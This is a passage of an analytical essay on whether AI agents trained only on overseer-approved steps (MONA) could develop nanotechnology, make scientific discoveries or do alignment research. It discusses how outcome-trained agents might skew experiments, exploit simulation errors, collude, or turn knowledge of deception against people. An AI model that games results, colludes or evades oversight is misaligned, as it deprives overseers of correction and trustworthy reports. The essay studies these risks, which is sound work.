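Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), a charitable funder's brief investigation, lists the performance that Drexler calculated. Devices would position molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres, roughly the width of a hydrogen atom. A factory could assemble a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours. Factories could also build more factories and double their number in the same time. After a day, one factory would have become about

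$$2^{86{,}400/10{,}000} \approx 400$$

factories, if nothing ran short.

Most of what people now call nanotechnology is different from molecular nanotechnology. The word usually covers any work with structures between about 1 and 100 nanometres across, including materials such as carbon nanotubes, which cannot assemble anything to order.

Yudkowsky likes the example partly because Drexler published detailed calculations for it and physics seems to allow it. The effects would also be very large, and an AI with its own molecular machines would no longer need human factories or workers. He says such machines could be "to bacteria as airplanes to birds", because strong chemical bonds would hold them together, whereas a folded protein keeps its shape mainly through much weaker forces. He treats these machines as a lower bound, since a very capable AI might find something better.

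However, Yudkowsky imagines machines that operate outdoors, gather their own energy and materials, and copy themselves. Drexler's factories would do none of this by themselves. In *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003), Drexler says they contain "no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". A nanofactory would stop if someone cut off its propane and electricity.

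### Whether it could work

Drexler's opponent in that exchange was Richard Smalley, who had won a Nobel Prize in chemistry. Smalley had argued that a machine would need many "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction, that the fingers would not fit, and that the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that his machines, like enzymes, needed no such fingers.

Smalley then asked what chemistry the machines would use. He said that enzymes work in water and cannot make steel or a silicon crystal. Drexler answered that holding molecules in position prevents most unwanted reactions, and that designers could choose different molecules if a combination gave the wrong product. Smalley suspected that very few combinations would work.

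Smalley's objection about fingers did not address what Drexler had proposed. Drexler also said that no scientist had been willing to endorse Smalley's claim about water, in a letter reproduced in *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004) from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded. But Smalley's question about how many reactions would work is a good one, and only experiments can answer it.

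The US Congress asked for an independent assessment, which appeared in the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006). The committee found that the technical arguments used accepted science but were hard to evaluate because many of the key ideas had not been demonstrated. It concluded that the speed, error rates and efficiency of such systems "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and recommended funding experiments. The committee compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on exploring space with rockets, published 58 years before people reached space, and to studies of space elevators, which nobody has built.

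Nine years later, Open Philanthropy still found no scientific consensus. The people it interviewed generally thought some form of the technology was possible in principle. One of them, the physicist Philip Moriarty, expected it to work with only a limited range of materials.

*Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), by a computational physicist who simulates matter at this scale, reviews the progress of the Nanofactory Collaboration, a group that wanted to build with diamond and similar materials because they are so stiff. One of the group's papers simulated a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The tool has to bond to the carbon, attach it to the surface, and then break its own bond with the carbon. In the simulation, it often pulled the carbon back off, failing four times out of five with a tip containing germanium and every time with silicon. A later paper reported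 that the germanium tip succeeded every time in a better simulation. The physicist found this surprising but did not know enough about the method to say whether it was wrong.

### What laboratories have done

*A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) collects the experiments on positioning atoms. Rintamaki is a student who hopes to make the technology work, so he has no obvious reason to understate the progress. In 1990, IBM researchers spelled "IBM" with 35 xenon atoms on a nickel surface at about −269 °C. In 2003, a group in Japan used purely mechanical force to remove single silicon atoms from a surface and put others back, at about −195 °C. By 2016, another group had built a rewritable memory that stored a kilobyte of data in the arrangement of single atoms.

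All this took place on flat surfaces. Moriarty told the physicist in 2023 that nobody had yet used such instruments to assemble "even a rudimentary 3D structure". His team, the only experimental group in the Nanofactory Collaboration, spent ten months on diamond and got only a few blurred images. Without a clear image, the team could not have told whether a carbon atom had gone where it should. It then moved to silicon, where it operated a tiny mechanical switch.

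Work with biological molecules has gone much further, because cells already contain molecular machines that people can modify. By 2006, according to the National Research Council, researchers had altered a rotating protein motor so that zinc stopped it and removing the zinc restarted it. Other researchers have folded DNA into boxes and flasks, and one team used a DNA device against tumours in mice. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to David Baker for designing new proteins by computer, and to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for AlphaFold.

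Protein machines are soft and mostly work in water, unlike the stiff, dry machines of *Nanosystems*. Drexler hopes to use soft machines to build stiffer ones. Richard Jones, another physicist Open Philanthropy interviewed, thought it completely unclear how anyone would make that transition, though he could not rule it out.

Past forecasts for molecular nanotechnology have been far too optimistic. In 1995 Drexler estimated that it would arrive around 2015, and in 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that it would arrive by 2010. In 2023 the physicist guessed that it would take at least 60 years at the current rate of research, if it happens at all.

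### How much faster an AI could go

Work that would take sixty years at the current rate might take much less with AI. In the discussion under *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, one commenter asked whether a million superintelligences could build something like a nanofactory in a few years with the help of a whole nation. The commenter put the chance at about 50%, but only 5% for a version made of diamond-like material, and said both figures were guesses. The physicist expected experiments to hold the AIs back, because laboratory work done by people goes at a human pace, and having robots do it would require someone to build an automated laboratory first.

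*Contra EY*, a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, makes a similar argument from the history of engineering. The Wright brothers took four years to build their first aeroplane, and mass production took another 23. Messenger RNA vaccines took 36 years to get from the laboratory to mass manufacture. The reply predicts that even a very intelligent AI would need at least 30 years before it could do without human hands. Some of its examples are weak. It counts 40 years from Einstein's theory of relativity to the atomic bomb, but only about seven passed between the discovery of nuclear fission and the bomb, because governments rushed the work.

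A person who shares Drexler's caution about the pace of engineering thought AI was unlikely to cut the time needed to develop nanotechnology by more than a factor of ten, from 60 years to six. Yudkowsky expects at most two years between the first AGI and its imitators, so the 60 years of work would have to go at least 30 times faster. If even a tenth of those 60 years went to experiments that can't be sped up, the project would take at least six years, however fast the AI did everything else.

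If a project spends most of its time waiting for laboratory results, an overseer who takes a day to decide whether to approve each experiment does not slow it down much. An agent trained on outcomes would have to wait for the same results.

### Judging the project stage by stage

The work would probably begin with theory and simulation. An overseer can judge whether a simulation is worth running, and a mistake wastes only computer time. Judging the result is harder. The equations that govern electrons are too difficult to solve exactly for systems of this size, so researchers use approximations. As the two simulations of the germanium tip show, even a specialist may not know which result to believe. She does not have to choose between them, because she can approve an experiment that would settle the question.

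The next stage is designing components. Experts can examine in detail a tool made of a few dozen atoms. Rintamaki says that the assembler design in *Nanosystems* has about four million atoms, and that nobody understands it well. A reviewer who checked one atom per second for eight hours a day would finish in about 139 working days, but would learn little about how the atoms behave together.

Engineers check computer chips, which contain billions of transistors, by testing small standard blocks and then checking how the blocks connect. An overseer could limit approval to designs that can be checked the same way. This would exclude some good designs and still miss some problems. For example, the Nanofactory Collaboration's carbon-placing tool was stable by itself, but when the researchers simulated two together, they found that the tips could fuse. An overseer who approved the tool after studying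 only one copy would have missed this.

Experiments are the easiest stage to approve. An overseer can understand a proposal to try silicon instead of diamond, even if she would not have thought of it, and a failed attempt ruins only a sample or a microscope tip. MONA does not reward the agent for an experiment's later results. But the agent and the overseer can read those results before the next step, so the agent can propose a better experiment and the overseer can approve it with more confidence.

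Assembly brings a problem with errors. The National Research Council pointed out that the chance of a critical mistake rises with the number of parts. Suppose a machine places the assembler's four million atoms one at a time and gets one in a million wrong. The chance of a perfect copy is then

$$(1 - 10^{-6})^{4{,}000{,}000} \approx e^{-4} \approx 1.8\%$$

A few misplaced atoms might do no harm, and a factory could discard bad parts before using them. The overseer could test samples from each batch and send back a design that tolerated too few mistakes.

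A factory that copies itself would be more worrying, but the overseer could still control its growth. If she inspected the factories for a week after each doubling, the 20 doublings from one factory to a million would take a little over 20 weeks, instead of the two or three days that Drexler's figures imply. This delay is long for a developer with a three-month lead, but short compared with the years of research before it.

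Approval is most likely to fail when someone releases self-copying machines into the open. The machines would meet weather, dirt, living things and people trying to stop them, and some would copy themselves incorrectly. A test in a sealed room could not reproduce all of this, and nobody could be sure of recalling the machines. The overseer might understand every part of the design and still be unable to estimate well what billions of copies would do over ten years.

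Known physical limits might help an overseer a little. *Grey goo is unlikely*, a sceptical examination of self-copying machines, notes that a shortage of iron often limits the growth of algae and bacteria. A machine that needed a rare material would also have trouble spreading, so designers could choose such a material as a safeguard. But this safeguard would not work for a plan that requires the machines to spread everywhere.

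### Learning the work from smaller tasks

Yudkowsky's point that nobody can practise building nanotechnology millions of times assumes that an AI must learn the job as a whole. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano replies that people will probably build systems that instead combine skills from smaller tasks where the results come quickly. Many people would take part in the large projects at first, and fewer later.

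Parts of the work suit this approach. Moriarty has suggested using machine learning to prepare microscope tips and position individual atoms. If each attempt took a minute, a million attempts would take one microscope almost two years, or a hundred microscopes about a week. Simulated tasks would be quicker. MONA could also use a measured result as the immediate reward if the whole task fitted into one step. The agent might then learn to exploit errors in the simulation and design tools that work only in simulation, but a laboratory test would probably reveal this.

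AlphaFold shows how well such training can work, but it learned from more than 100,000 protein structures that scientists had worked out over several decades. No comparable collection exists for mechanosynthesis, so laboratories would have to produce the examples first.

Yudkowsky's argument is stronger for combining the parts into a working system. Drexler says that "a collection of uncoordinated science projects" cannot achieve molecular manufacturing, because the parts have to work as a whole. Nobody could practise building a complete nanofactory a thousand times before the first one existed. But the last step need not be very large. Rintamaki suggests milestones that run from a single mechanical reaction to a small three-dimensional structure, a motor, an assembler, and finally an object large enough to see. An agent that had helped make hundreds of small structures and dozens of motors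 would know a good deal about combining parts before it tried an assembler.

Christiano also expects that by the time an AI can develop nanotechnology, people will have seen earlier systems do something slightly less impressive. His reason is that developers constantly train AI systems to do impressive things, which works against a system that holds back. He does not find this entirely reassuring, since he thinks those earlier systems will either have advanced research enormously or have killed people in more ordinary ways.

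If he is right, an overseer would probably have seen something similar before she received a complete design for a nanofactory. She would have learned from simpler machines and would probably have better tools for checking the next one. This would help less if progress were fast. She could come to understand a lot if five years passed between the first motor and the first assembler, but not if only five weeks did.

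### Dividing the design work

Drexler also argues for using "open agencies" for work of this kind, in place of a single opaque agent. Different AI systems would suggest plans, criticise them, and carry out limited tasks, while people chose which plans to follow. For a nanofactory, one system might propose a tool, a second look for unwanted reactions, and a third plan the experiment.

One objection is that if the work is divided among several systems, either they will be too limited to be useful or one of them will contain a dangerous AGI. Drexler replies that he assumes the systems will not collude, not that their intelligence is limited. He thinks developers can prevent collusion, for example by training the systems differently and restricting how they communicate.

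Yudkowsky doubts that AI systems can safely watch one another. To find deception, they have to think about minds, other AIs and deception itself, which he considers the most dangerous subjects. In reply to Drexler, he said it would be much safer to build one AI that thinks only about nanotechnology and a single use for it. Developers would attach an alarm that went off if the AI began to think about people or AI systems, and would abandon the research if it did. He still expected this to fail. When someone asked how he knew that the technology needed for a pivotal act could be designed without thinking about minds, he mainly defended the physics.

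His reply is a reasonable objection to AI systems that police each other, but Drexler's division of labour does not depend entirely on such policing. A laboratory can test a tool regardless of which system proposed it. Another researcher found Drexler convincing about large groups of systems but agreed with Yudkowsky about pairs. This researcher pointed to algorithms that use guesses to find an answer faster, where the guesses do not affect whether the answer is correct. For example, an AI could suggest where to look for a useful reaction while an ordinary program did the calculation.

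People or an AI would still have to keep track of how the whole design fits together. If people could do this, approval-bounded agents could do much of the remaining work. If only an AI could, the overseer would be approving pieces of a design she did not understand. *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic overview, says that Drexler does not explore enough when people might still want agents.

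### What the example shows about approval

Nothing in the history of the field shows that developing molecular nanotechnology requires plans nobody could approve. Drexler described the goal and much of the theory without help from AI. The recorded difficulties are mostly ones that people understand, such as tools that stick together and surfaces that are hard to see. Solving them may take new ideas, and a design might become too complicated to review, but an overseer could test many of the ideas with few resources before relying on them. Development therefore looks more limited by labour than Yudkowsky's account of invention suggests. Molecular nanotechnology may also be impossible, in which case no agent could develop it.

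Melting the GPUs is different because it requires releasing the machines everywhere at once. The example therefore shows only that an overseer could not approve one imagined use of nanotechnology, which is too narrow to establish premise 2. Uploading researchers' minds would use the same technology inside a laboratory, where the overseer's main difficulty would be judging the copied minds.

Someone with a desktop nanofactory would still have to find a way to use it to end the acute risk period. In his reply to Drexler, Yudkowsky indicated that the easier act he has in mind also uses nanotechnology, but for a simpler task than destroying GPUs. He did not say whether the machines would have to leave the laboratory.

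## Scientific discovery through approved steps

Developing nanotechnology would consist largely of experiments, and an overseer could judge most of them one at a time. Research in general might work the same way. An approval-bounded agent gets credit only for what an overseer thinks is good beforehand, but it could still discover something nobody knew, because the overseer can approve an experiment without knowing its result. A chemist, for example, can agree that a compound is worth testing when she has no idea what the test will show. It is unclear whether a series of experiments that each looked worth doing can lead to something nobody could have planned.

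### Who approves what

Suppose an agent looking for a way to protect wheat from a fungus proposes spraying infected seedlings with a compound that soil bacteria produce. A plant pathologist rates how much the experiment would help the search, a safety officer checks that the fungus cannot escape from the greenhouse, and a laboratory manager decides whether the experiment is worth the money. The agent's reward might be the pathologist's rating minus a penalty for the cost, or zero if the safety officer objects. All three judge the written proposal before anyone runs the experiment.

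*MONA* advises making a step the largest unit that people can evaluate accurately. In a laboratory, this is often one experiment, including its protocol and the measurements that would count as success. A pathologist reviewing an AI agent's work would have nothing to judge if the agent simply proposed to find a treatment, but rating every pipette movement would mean judging thousands of actions that make sense only as parts of an experiment.

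Steps can be larger where mistakes do little harm. A week-long search of a database uses only computing time, so the pathologist can approve the whole search at once. She should take much smaller steps with anything that grows outdoors. She can also approve a range of actions, such as spraying any compound from a given catalogue, below a set dose, in a sealed greenhouse. *MONA* discusses a "safe envelope" of this kind for an agent that manages work in a data centre, and warns that such limits are hard to draw in the real world, where there are usually many ways to do anything. For example, two harmless compounds from the catalogue might react to form a poisonous one.

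### What a result may change

The pathologist rates the first experiment 0.4 out of 1 because she doubts that the compound will get into the leaf. The compound then protects almost every seedling. Outcome-based training would now give the agent a high reward for proposing the experiment. Under MONA, approval must not depend on outcomes, so the reward stays at 0.4. But both the pathologist and the agent can read the result, so when the agent proposes trying the compound on older plants, she rates the proposal 0.9 instead of the 0.1 she would have given it a week earlier.

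This matters if the agent can influence the result. It could, for example, make the compound look good by testing it on seedlings that had hardly caught the fungus. As with the easy tests in the coding example, MONA doesn't reward the agent for the high ratings that would follow, so training wouldn't teach it this trick unless the pathologist happened to prefer the healthier seedlings when she read the proposal.

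An overseer will sometimes approve the wrong step. In the comments under the post about *MONA*, Shah gives the example of an agent that is booking a restaurant table when its overseer carelessly approves a click on the menu. The overseer can see what has happened so far, so at the next step she approves going back. Shah expects an agent trained this way to be somewhat inefficient but not useless. Similarly, a laboratory that approved a pointless experiment would lose a week and then try something else.

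Outcomes are harder to keep out of the reward when the overseer learns from them for years. If twenty of the agent's strangest proposals have worked, the pathologist may start rating its proposals highly whether or not she understands them. The agent then earns reward for strategies that only their results can justify. Commenters on *MONA* discussed a similar arrangement, in which a trusted but weaker AI takes advice from a stronger one and gradually learns which advice works. One reply was that the weaker AI would learn to accept all the advice and stop constraining the stronger one. To avoid this, the pathologist would have to let results change what she believes about wheat and fungi, but not how much she trusts the agent. This would be difficult, since scientists reasonably trust colleagues who keep being right.

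Developers could also let the agent look a few steps ahead in training, as in *MONA*'s grid experiment. In the greenhouse, the agent might learn from a week of results but not from a year's. It would learn more about what works, but it could also be rewarded for cheating that succeeds within the week.

### Two hundred long shots

An overseer can also miss discoveries by being too strict about each experiment. Suppose the agent has 200 hypotheses about what might stop the fungus. They are independent of one another, and each has a 1% chance of being right. If the pathologist approves only experiments with at least a 5% chance of success, she approves none of them. If she approves all 200, and the tests are reliable, the chance of at least one success is

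$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 87\%$$

and on average two of the hypotheses will turn out to be right.

However, grouping experiments together does not turn bad bets into good ones. Suppose she set the limit at 5% because a treatment is worth as much to her as 20 experiments cost. Testing all 200 hypotheses would then cost ten times what a treatment is worth, so she is right to refuse. If a treatment is worth the cost of 300 experiments, each test on its own is worth three times its cost, and her limit was a mistake from the start. Considering all the experiments together mainly helps her notice the mistake, because a rule that sounds prudent for one experiment guarantees that she will never find anything. If she runs them one at a time and stops at the first success, she will also pay for only about 87 on average, rather than all 200.

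A human colleague might keep suggesting long shots despite her rule, but an approval-bounded agent would learn from her ratings to stop, and she might never find out what she was missing.

The 87% figure depends on the hypotheses being independent. Suppose instead that they all depend on the fungus entering through the leaf's pores. There is a 10% chance that it does, and if so, each hypothesis has a 10% chance of being right. Each still has a 1% chance overall, but the chance that at least one is right falls to about 10%, because they are all wrong if the fungus enters some other way. So the pathologist should ask for 200 hypotheses of different kinds.

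Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that the company's AI models designed proteins for 15 targets after an initial prompt, with little further human involvement. For two of the models, more than 20% of the designs succeeded in tests, but the rate for individual targets ranged from 0% to 90%. If each design had an independent 20% chance of success, ten designs for one target would include at least one success about 89% of the time. The targets with no successes suggest that designs for the same target tend to fail together. Still, people could see that the designs were worth testing without predicting which ones would work.

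If all 200 experiments were treated as one step, a dangerous one could go unnoticed. The pathologist can avoid this by approving the cost of the whole portfolio at once while the safety officer checks each experiment separately. At ten minutes each, the checks would take about 33 hours.

### Ideas and odd patterns in biology

Several AI systems have proposed hypotheses that scientists found worth pursuing. One is Google's co-scientist, a research assistant built on language models. José Penadés of Imperial College London had spent ten years studying how certain bacteria become resistant to antibiotics. His group had concluded, but not yet published, that the bacteria pick up tails from different viruses, which lets them spread between species. Sözcü's *Yapay zekadan hızlı çözüm! Bilim insanlarının yıllarını alan sonuca iki günde ulaştı*, which relays a BBC report, says the co-scientist reached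 the same conclusion in two days. Surprised, Penadés asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and the company said it did not.

Penadés could recognise the hypothesis because he already had the answer, so the episode is weak evidence about whether he would have approved it ten years earlier. But the co-scientist also suggested an idea that his group had never considered, and the group began working on it. This is better evidence about approval, since experts judged an unfamiliar idea worth their time before they knew whether it was right.

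In May 2025, the nonprofit FutureHouse announced Robin, a system that went through more than one round of experiments. Robin suggested drugs for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, and people tested them on cells. Robin then analysed the results and proposed a follow-up experiment and more drugs, including ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already used to treat glaucoma. A specialist could have approved each round using the results of the one before, since testing a known drug on cells costs little and is a long way from treating a patient. Kosmos, a later system from the same group, can work for hours between human checks. Outside scientists judged about 79% of the statements in its reports to be accurate, so someone who relied on those reports without checking them would often build on a mistake.

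In September 2026 Anthropic announced a finding that began with a much looser instruction. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, the company's biologists asked its model Claude to search an enormous database of DNA for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. About 950 copies of the model worked for 21 hours. Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA* reports that they identified more than 200,000 of these enzymes and narrowed them to about 3,500, then to 20. One copy noticed that some viruses that attack bacteria had a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats beside the gene for one of the enzymes. It counted the repeats, compared the arrangement with known systems, searched the literature for earlier descriptions, and wrote a report for the scientists.

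The repeats looked something like CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic's scientists did all the laboratory work, and their first experiments suggest that the repeats produce short pieces of RNA. Nobody knows yet what the system does. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* adds that other scientists had not reviewed the results, and that a Stanford team had independently described a similar but distinct system.

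An overseer could have approved all of this in stages. The search only read stored data, the laboratory did not handle anything that infects people, and looking at the DNA next to a gene is a standard way to guess what the gene does. The overseer did not need to approve a search for this particular pattern in advance, which nobody could have done. The riskiest step for an approval-bounded agent would have been deciding what was interesting, because it would have learned this from its overseer's ratings. It would probably have noticed the repeats, because biologists have watched for such patterns since CRISPR, but it might have ignored an oddity that no biologist would find interesting.

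How much the model did by itself is in dispute. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) claims that Claude worked "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reported objections from Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a scientist at the University of Copenhagen. He told elDiarioAR, in *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*, that his group had identified the same sequences in 2022 but had not published them, and that they are nothing like CRISPR. He had shared drafts of his thesis with Claude. He says he cannot prove that Claude used the drafts, and thinks it more likely that Anthropic's scientists knew more at the start and guided the search more closely than the announcement suggests.

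If the model learned about the sequences from Mestre's drafts, the finding is very little evidence of what AI can discover. If the scientists guided it closely, the work was closer to a search in which experts approve each stage. Either way, if Mestre is right that the sequences match, people had already found them without relying on AI to make the discovery, so the task was limited by labour rather than insight. Anthropic's estimate that an experienced scientist could do this kind of analysis in weeks to months supports this. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist quoted by Scripps News, thinks AI is good at finding a needle in a haystack and less good at the "imaginative breakthrough".

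### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics suits AI systems better, because it often has a clear test of success and doesn't require waiting for laboratory experiments. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to rewrite programs and keeps the versions that do best on an automatic test. Nobody approves the individual rewrites or has to understand why they help. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969.

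A test like this cannot show whether a result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager wrote that the company's GPT-5 model had solved ten open problems from a list by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to an account reposted on SoylentNews, Thomas Bloom, who runs the website listing the problems, replied that "open" there meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed.

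OpenAI made a far larger claim a year later. On 6 October 2026 it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems, or roughly eleven for every family of results it published. Most results came from one fixed procedure and used, on average, as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive product for the public. The exceptions included a result on the Riemann zeta function, which people also edited for readability.

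This was another portfolio, and it was easy to approve. An overseer can agree to three hours of computing on each of 4,000 problems without knowing which ones will be solved or how. She is approving very large steps, since she judges nothing that happens within the three hours, but a failed proof does little harm.

Checking the results was harder. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Even for these, someone has to check that the formal statement means what the paper claims, that the result is new, and that it matters. The other results need human readers. If a specialist took two weeks over each manuscript, reading the 719 manuscripts would take one person almost 28 years.

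OpenAI published 722 papers on math problems and withdrew three of them within a day. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that a wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI also corrected 14 more. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, the company found the problems in its own audit and said it had released about half the results without full verification. An overseer who had approved the first paper and then judged the other two by whether they followed from it would have approved all three. Any research that proceeds by approved steps is at risk of errors of this kind.

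As of mid-October, independent checking had hardly begun. OpenAI had consulted a panel of mathematicians on how to release the work, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says the panel had not endorsed the findings. The findings included claimed solutions to several famous problems, one open since the 1940s. The month before, OpenAI had announced a solution to a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the solution took 88 hours to find and 17 more to formalise and verify. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem accused OpenAI of using their data and ideas, which it denied.

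In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the manuscript on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. The proof may still be correct, in which case an expert would have rejected a true result in his own field after seeing the whole argument. That would be a small example of the problem with requiring approval. The same mathematician asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the high-profile results and got the answer that it was "a serious hallucination". Without a full check, nobody can tell whether an overseer who relied on that answer would have avoided an error or lost a discovery.

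### How the systems learned to do it

These results are good evidence that people can check many discoveries they did not make, but much weaker evidence that approval-bounded training would have produced them. AlphaEvolve selects programs by their scores. OpenAI has not disclosed its mathematical model's name or prompts, but developers usually teach models mathematics by rewarding correct answers or proofs, however the model reached them. A model trained this way may have learned habits of thought that no mathematician would have approved at the time, though people can use the finished proof without approving those habits.

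Mathematics also shows how much depends on what counts as an action. If the action is submitting a finished proof, an overseer can approve it because it passed a computer check, and she learns this before anyone relies on the theorem. An agent trained this way could use any strategy to find the proof. If each line of reasoning is an action, she has to judge each line before she knows whether the proof will succeed. Approving only finished proofs gives up most of what approval was meant to provide, since it is outcome-based training with a very reliable measurement. That is probably acceptable for theorems, but nobody has a measurement nearly as reliable for a biology experiment or a new machine.

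A mathematician can usually tell whether a line of a proof follows from the ones before it, but to approve it she must also see why it might help. A correct proof can contain a definition on page 3 that looks pointless until page 40. One commenter on *MONA* suggests telling human raters to mark down a leap they cannot follow, even if it is correct, and to prefer several steps that each make sense and reach the same conclusion. An agent trained on such ratings would probably have written something the editor could read, but it might also have failed to find proofs that depend on an unexplained definition.

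Researchers could study this using OpenAI's release, which includes shortened summaries of the model's reasoning for ten families of results. They could show mathematicians only the beginning of a summary and ask them to rate the next step alongside some alternatives. If the mathematicians usually preferred the step that led to the proof, requiring approval would have hindered the model little in those cases. Ten successes are a small and favourable sample, though, and a summary written afterwards probably makes the reasoning look more sensible than it was.

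### Discoveries that looked wrong at first

Many discoveries began with an odd observation and no plan. Anthropic points out that biologists first noticed CRISPR as an unusual repeated sequence in bacteria, and that an enzyme now essential for copying DNA came from a microbe in a Yellowstone hot spring. An overseer who approved only work with a clear path to gene editing or medical tests would have approved neither study, but one who valued finding out what lives in hot springs would have easily approved the second, even though she could not have foreseen its use.

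Other discoveries contradicted what experts believed. In the early 1980s most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on acid and stress, and doubted that bacteria could live in the stomach for long. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren thought, correctly, that a bacterium was responsible. An overseer who doubted their theory could still have approved most of their work, because the answer would matter and it was inexpensive to take samples from patients who were already having their stomachs examined and try to grow bacteria from them. The overseer would probably have refused to let Marshall drink a culture of the bacteria, as he did in 1984, but the discovery did not depend on it. The bacteria first grew because the laboratory left some dishes over a long Easter weekend, when it normally threw them away after two days. Nobody had proposed waiting longer, so an overseer would have had no proposal to approve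 or reject.

Katalin Karikó's work on messenger RNA is a harder case for approval. In the 1990s she repeatedly failed to get grants to develop treatments from it. The reviewers had sensible reasons, since the molecule broke down easily and caused inflammation. She and Drew Weissman published a way to reduce the inflammation in 2005, and their method later helped make the Covid-19 vaccines possible. A better explanation in 1995 might not have won the reviewers over, because Karikó did not yet know how to solve the problem. Someone funding many long shots might have supported her, but would have had to keep paying through years of disappointing results.

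A simple calculation shows why one strange step matters so much. Suppose a discovery takes ten steps in a row, and an overseer approves each good step 90% of the time. She approves the whole series with probability

$$0.9^{10} \approx 35\%$$

If three independent routes lead to the same discovery, the chance that the overseer approves at least one of them is about 72%, so ordinary caution does not greatly reduce her chance of reaching it. But if every route includes one step that looks like a mistake, as AlphaGo's move 37 did, and she approves such steps only 5% of the time, the chance that she approves any given route falls to about 2%. The chance that she approves at least one of the three falls to about 6%.

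An agent that can explain the strange step in advance might raise that 5% considerably. It could also propose a small test that shows whether the step works, as Marshall and Warren could with their samples. Such a test isn't possible for a move during a game of Go, or for a plan that people could carry out only once. Sometimes the agent will have no explanation, because it has only noticed that such steps tend to work. An agent trained on results can act on that observation, but an approval-bounded agent first has to persuade its overseer that the observation is worth acting on.

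## Alignment research done by AI

Approval-bounded agents might help end the acute risk period indirectly, by doing alignment research that helps people build a stronger system. If people had good reason to trust that research, they could use it to make a more capable AI safe, and then give that AI the tasks that the first agents were too weak for. The first agents' inability to do those tasks would then matter much less. Most other discoveries don't have this effect; a working nanofactory, for example, would leave the next AI just as hard to align.

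Alignment research has to meet a high standard before people can trust it, though. If they rely on research that is wrong, they may switch on a system they can't control, and they might not get a second attempt.

### Whether the researcher would already be dangerous

Yudkowsky expects any AI that could improve on human alignment research to be dangerous, because of how powerful its thinking would have to be. It would have to think about AI code, human psychology, how minds acquire goals, and how one mind deceives another. An AI that understood these things better than people do could use that understanding against them. If he is right, people would have to solve much of the alignment problem before they could have a safe AI that does this research.

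Christiano disagrees. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he divides research into smaller jobs, such as suggesting ideas, noticing problems with them and proposing changes. He expects AI to make small contributions to all of these well before it can double the pace of AI research. By the time it can double that pace, he says, it should also be able to greatly speed up alignment research.

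Christiano grants that this doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that alignment needs ten more years of work at the present pace, and that someone will build a lethal AI in six. If AI doubles the pace of both, alignment takes five years and the lethal AI arrives in three, which is still too soon. If AI makes alignment research four times as fast and everything else twice as fast, alignment is ready in two and a half years, six months before the lethal AI. Christiano's argument gives good reason to think that AI can help before it becomes dangerous, but the help is enough only if alignment research speeds up more than everything else, or if developers slow down.

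Rohin Shah, one of the researchers behind MONA, is also more optimistic than Yudkowsky about getting useful research from AI safely. The reasoning behind MONA may explain his optimism, because an agent rewarded only for steps its overseer approves gains nothing in training from a long plan to acquire power, even if it becomes very good at research.

Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher now at Anthropic, makes a similar point in his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* Alignment research has a long-term aim, but an AI that designs one experiment doesn't need to care about anything beyond that experiment. One way he mentions to build such an AI is to combine short-sighted training with far-sighted approval, as MONA does. He agrees that alignment research involves more dangerous subjects than most science does. But companies already train their models on internet text that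 covers psychology, computer security and alignment itself, so he thinks the added risk is worth taking.

AI systems have since done some alignment research without any catastrophe. This is slight evidence against Yudkowsky's view, but he could fairly reply that AI systems have not yet done better than people at the hard parts.

### The plan that OpenAI gave up

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever. Its goal, as Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* recalls, was to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". Leike and Sutskever reasoned that existing methods depended on people supervising AI, and that people would not be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves. They therefore planned to build this automated researcher and run it with a great deal of computing power. They gave themselves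 four years, and OpenAI promised them a fifth of the computing power it had already secured.

OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, less than a year after forming it, when Sutskever and Leike left. Leike wrote that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. The plan ended before anyone had properly tested it, so its end is better evidence of OpenAI's priorities than of whether AI can do alignment research.

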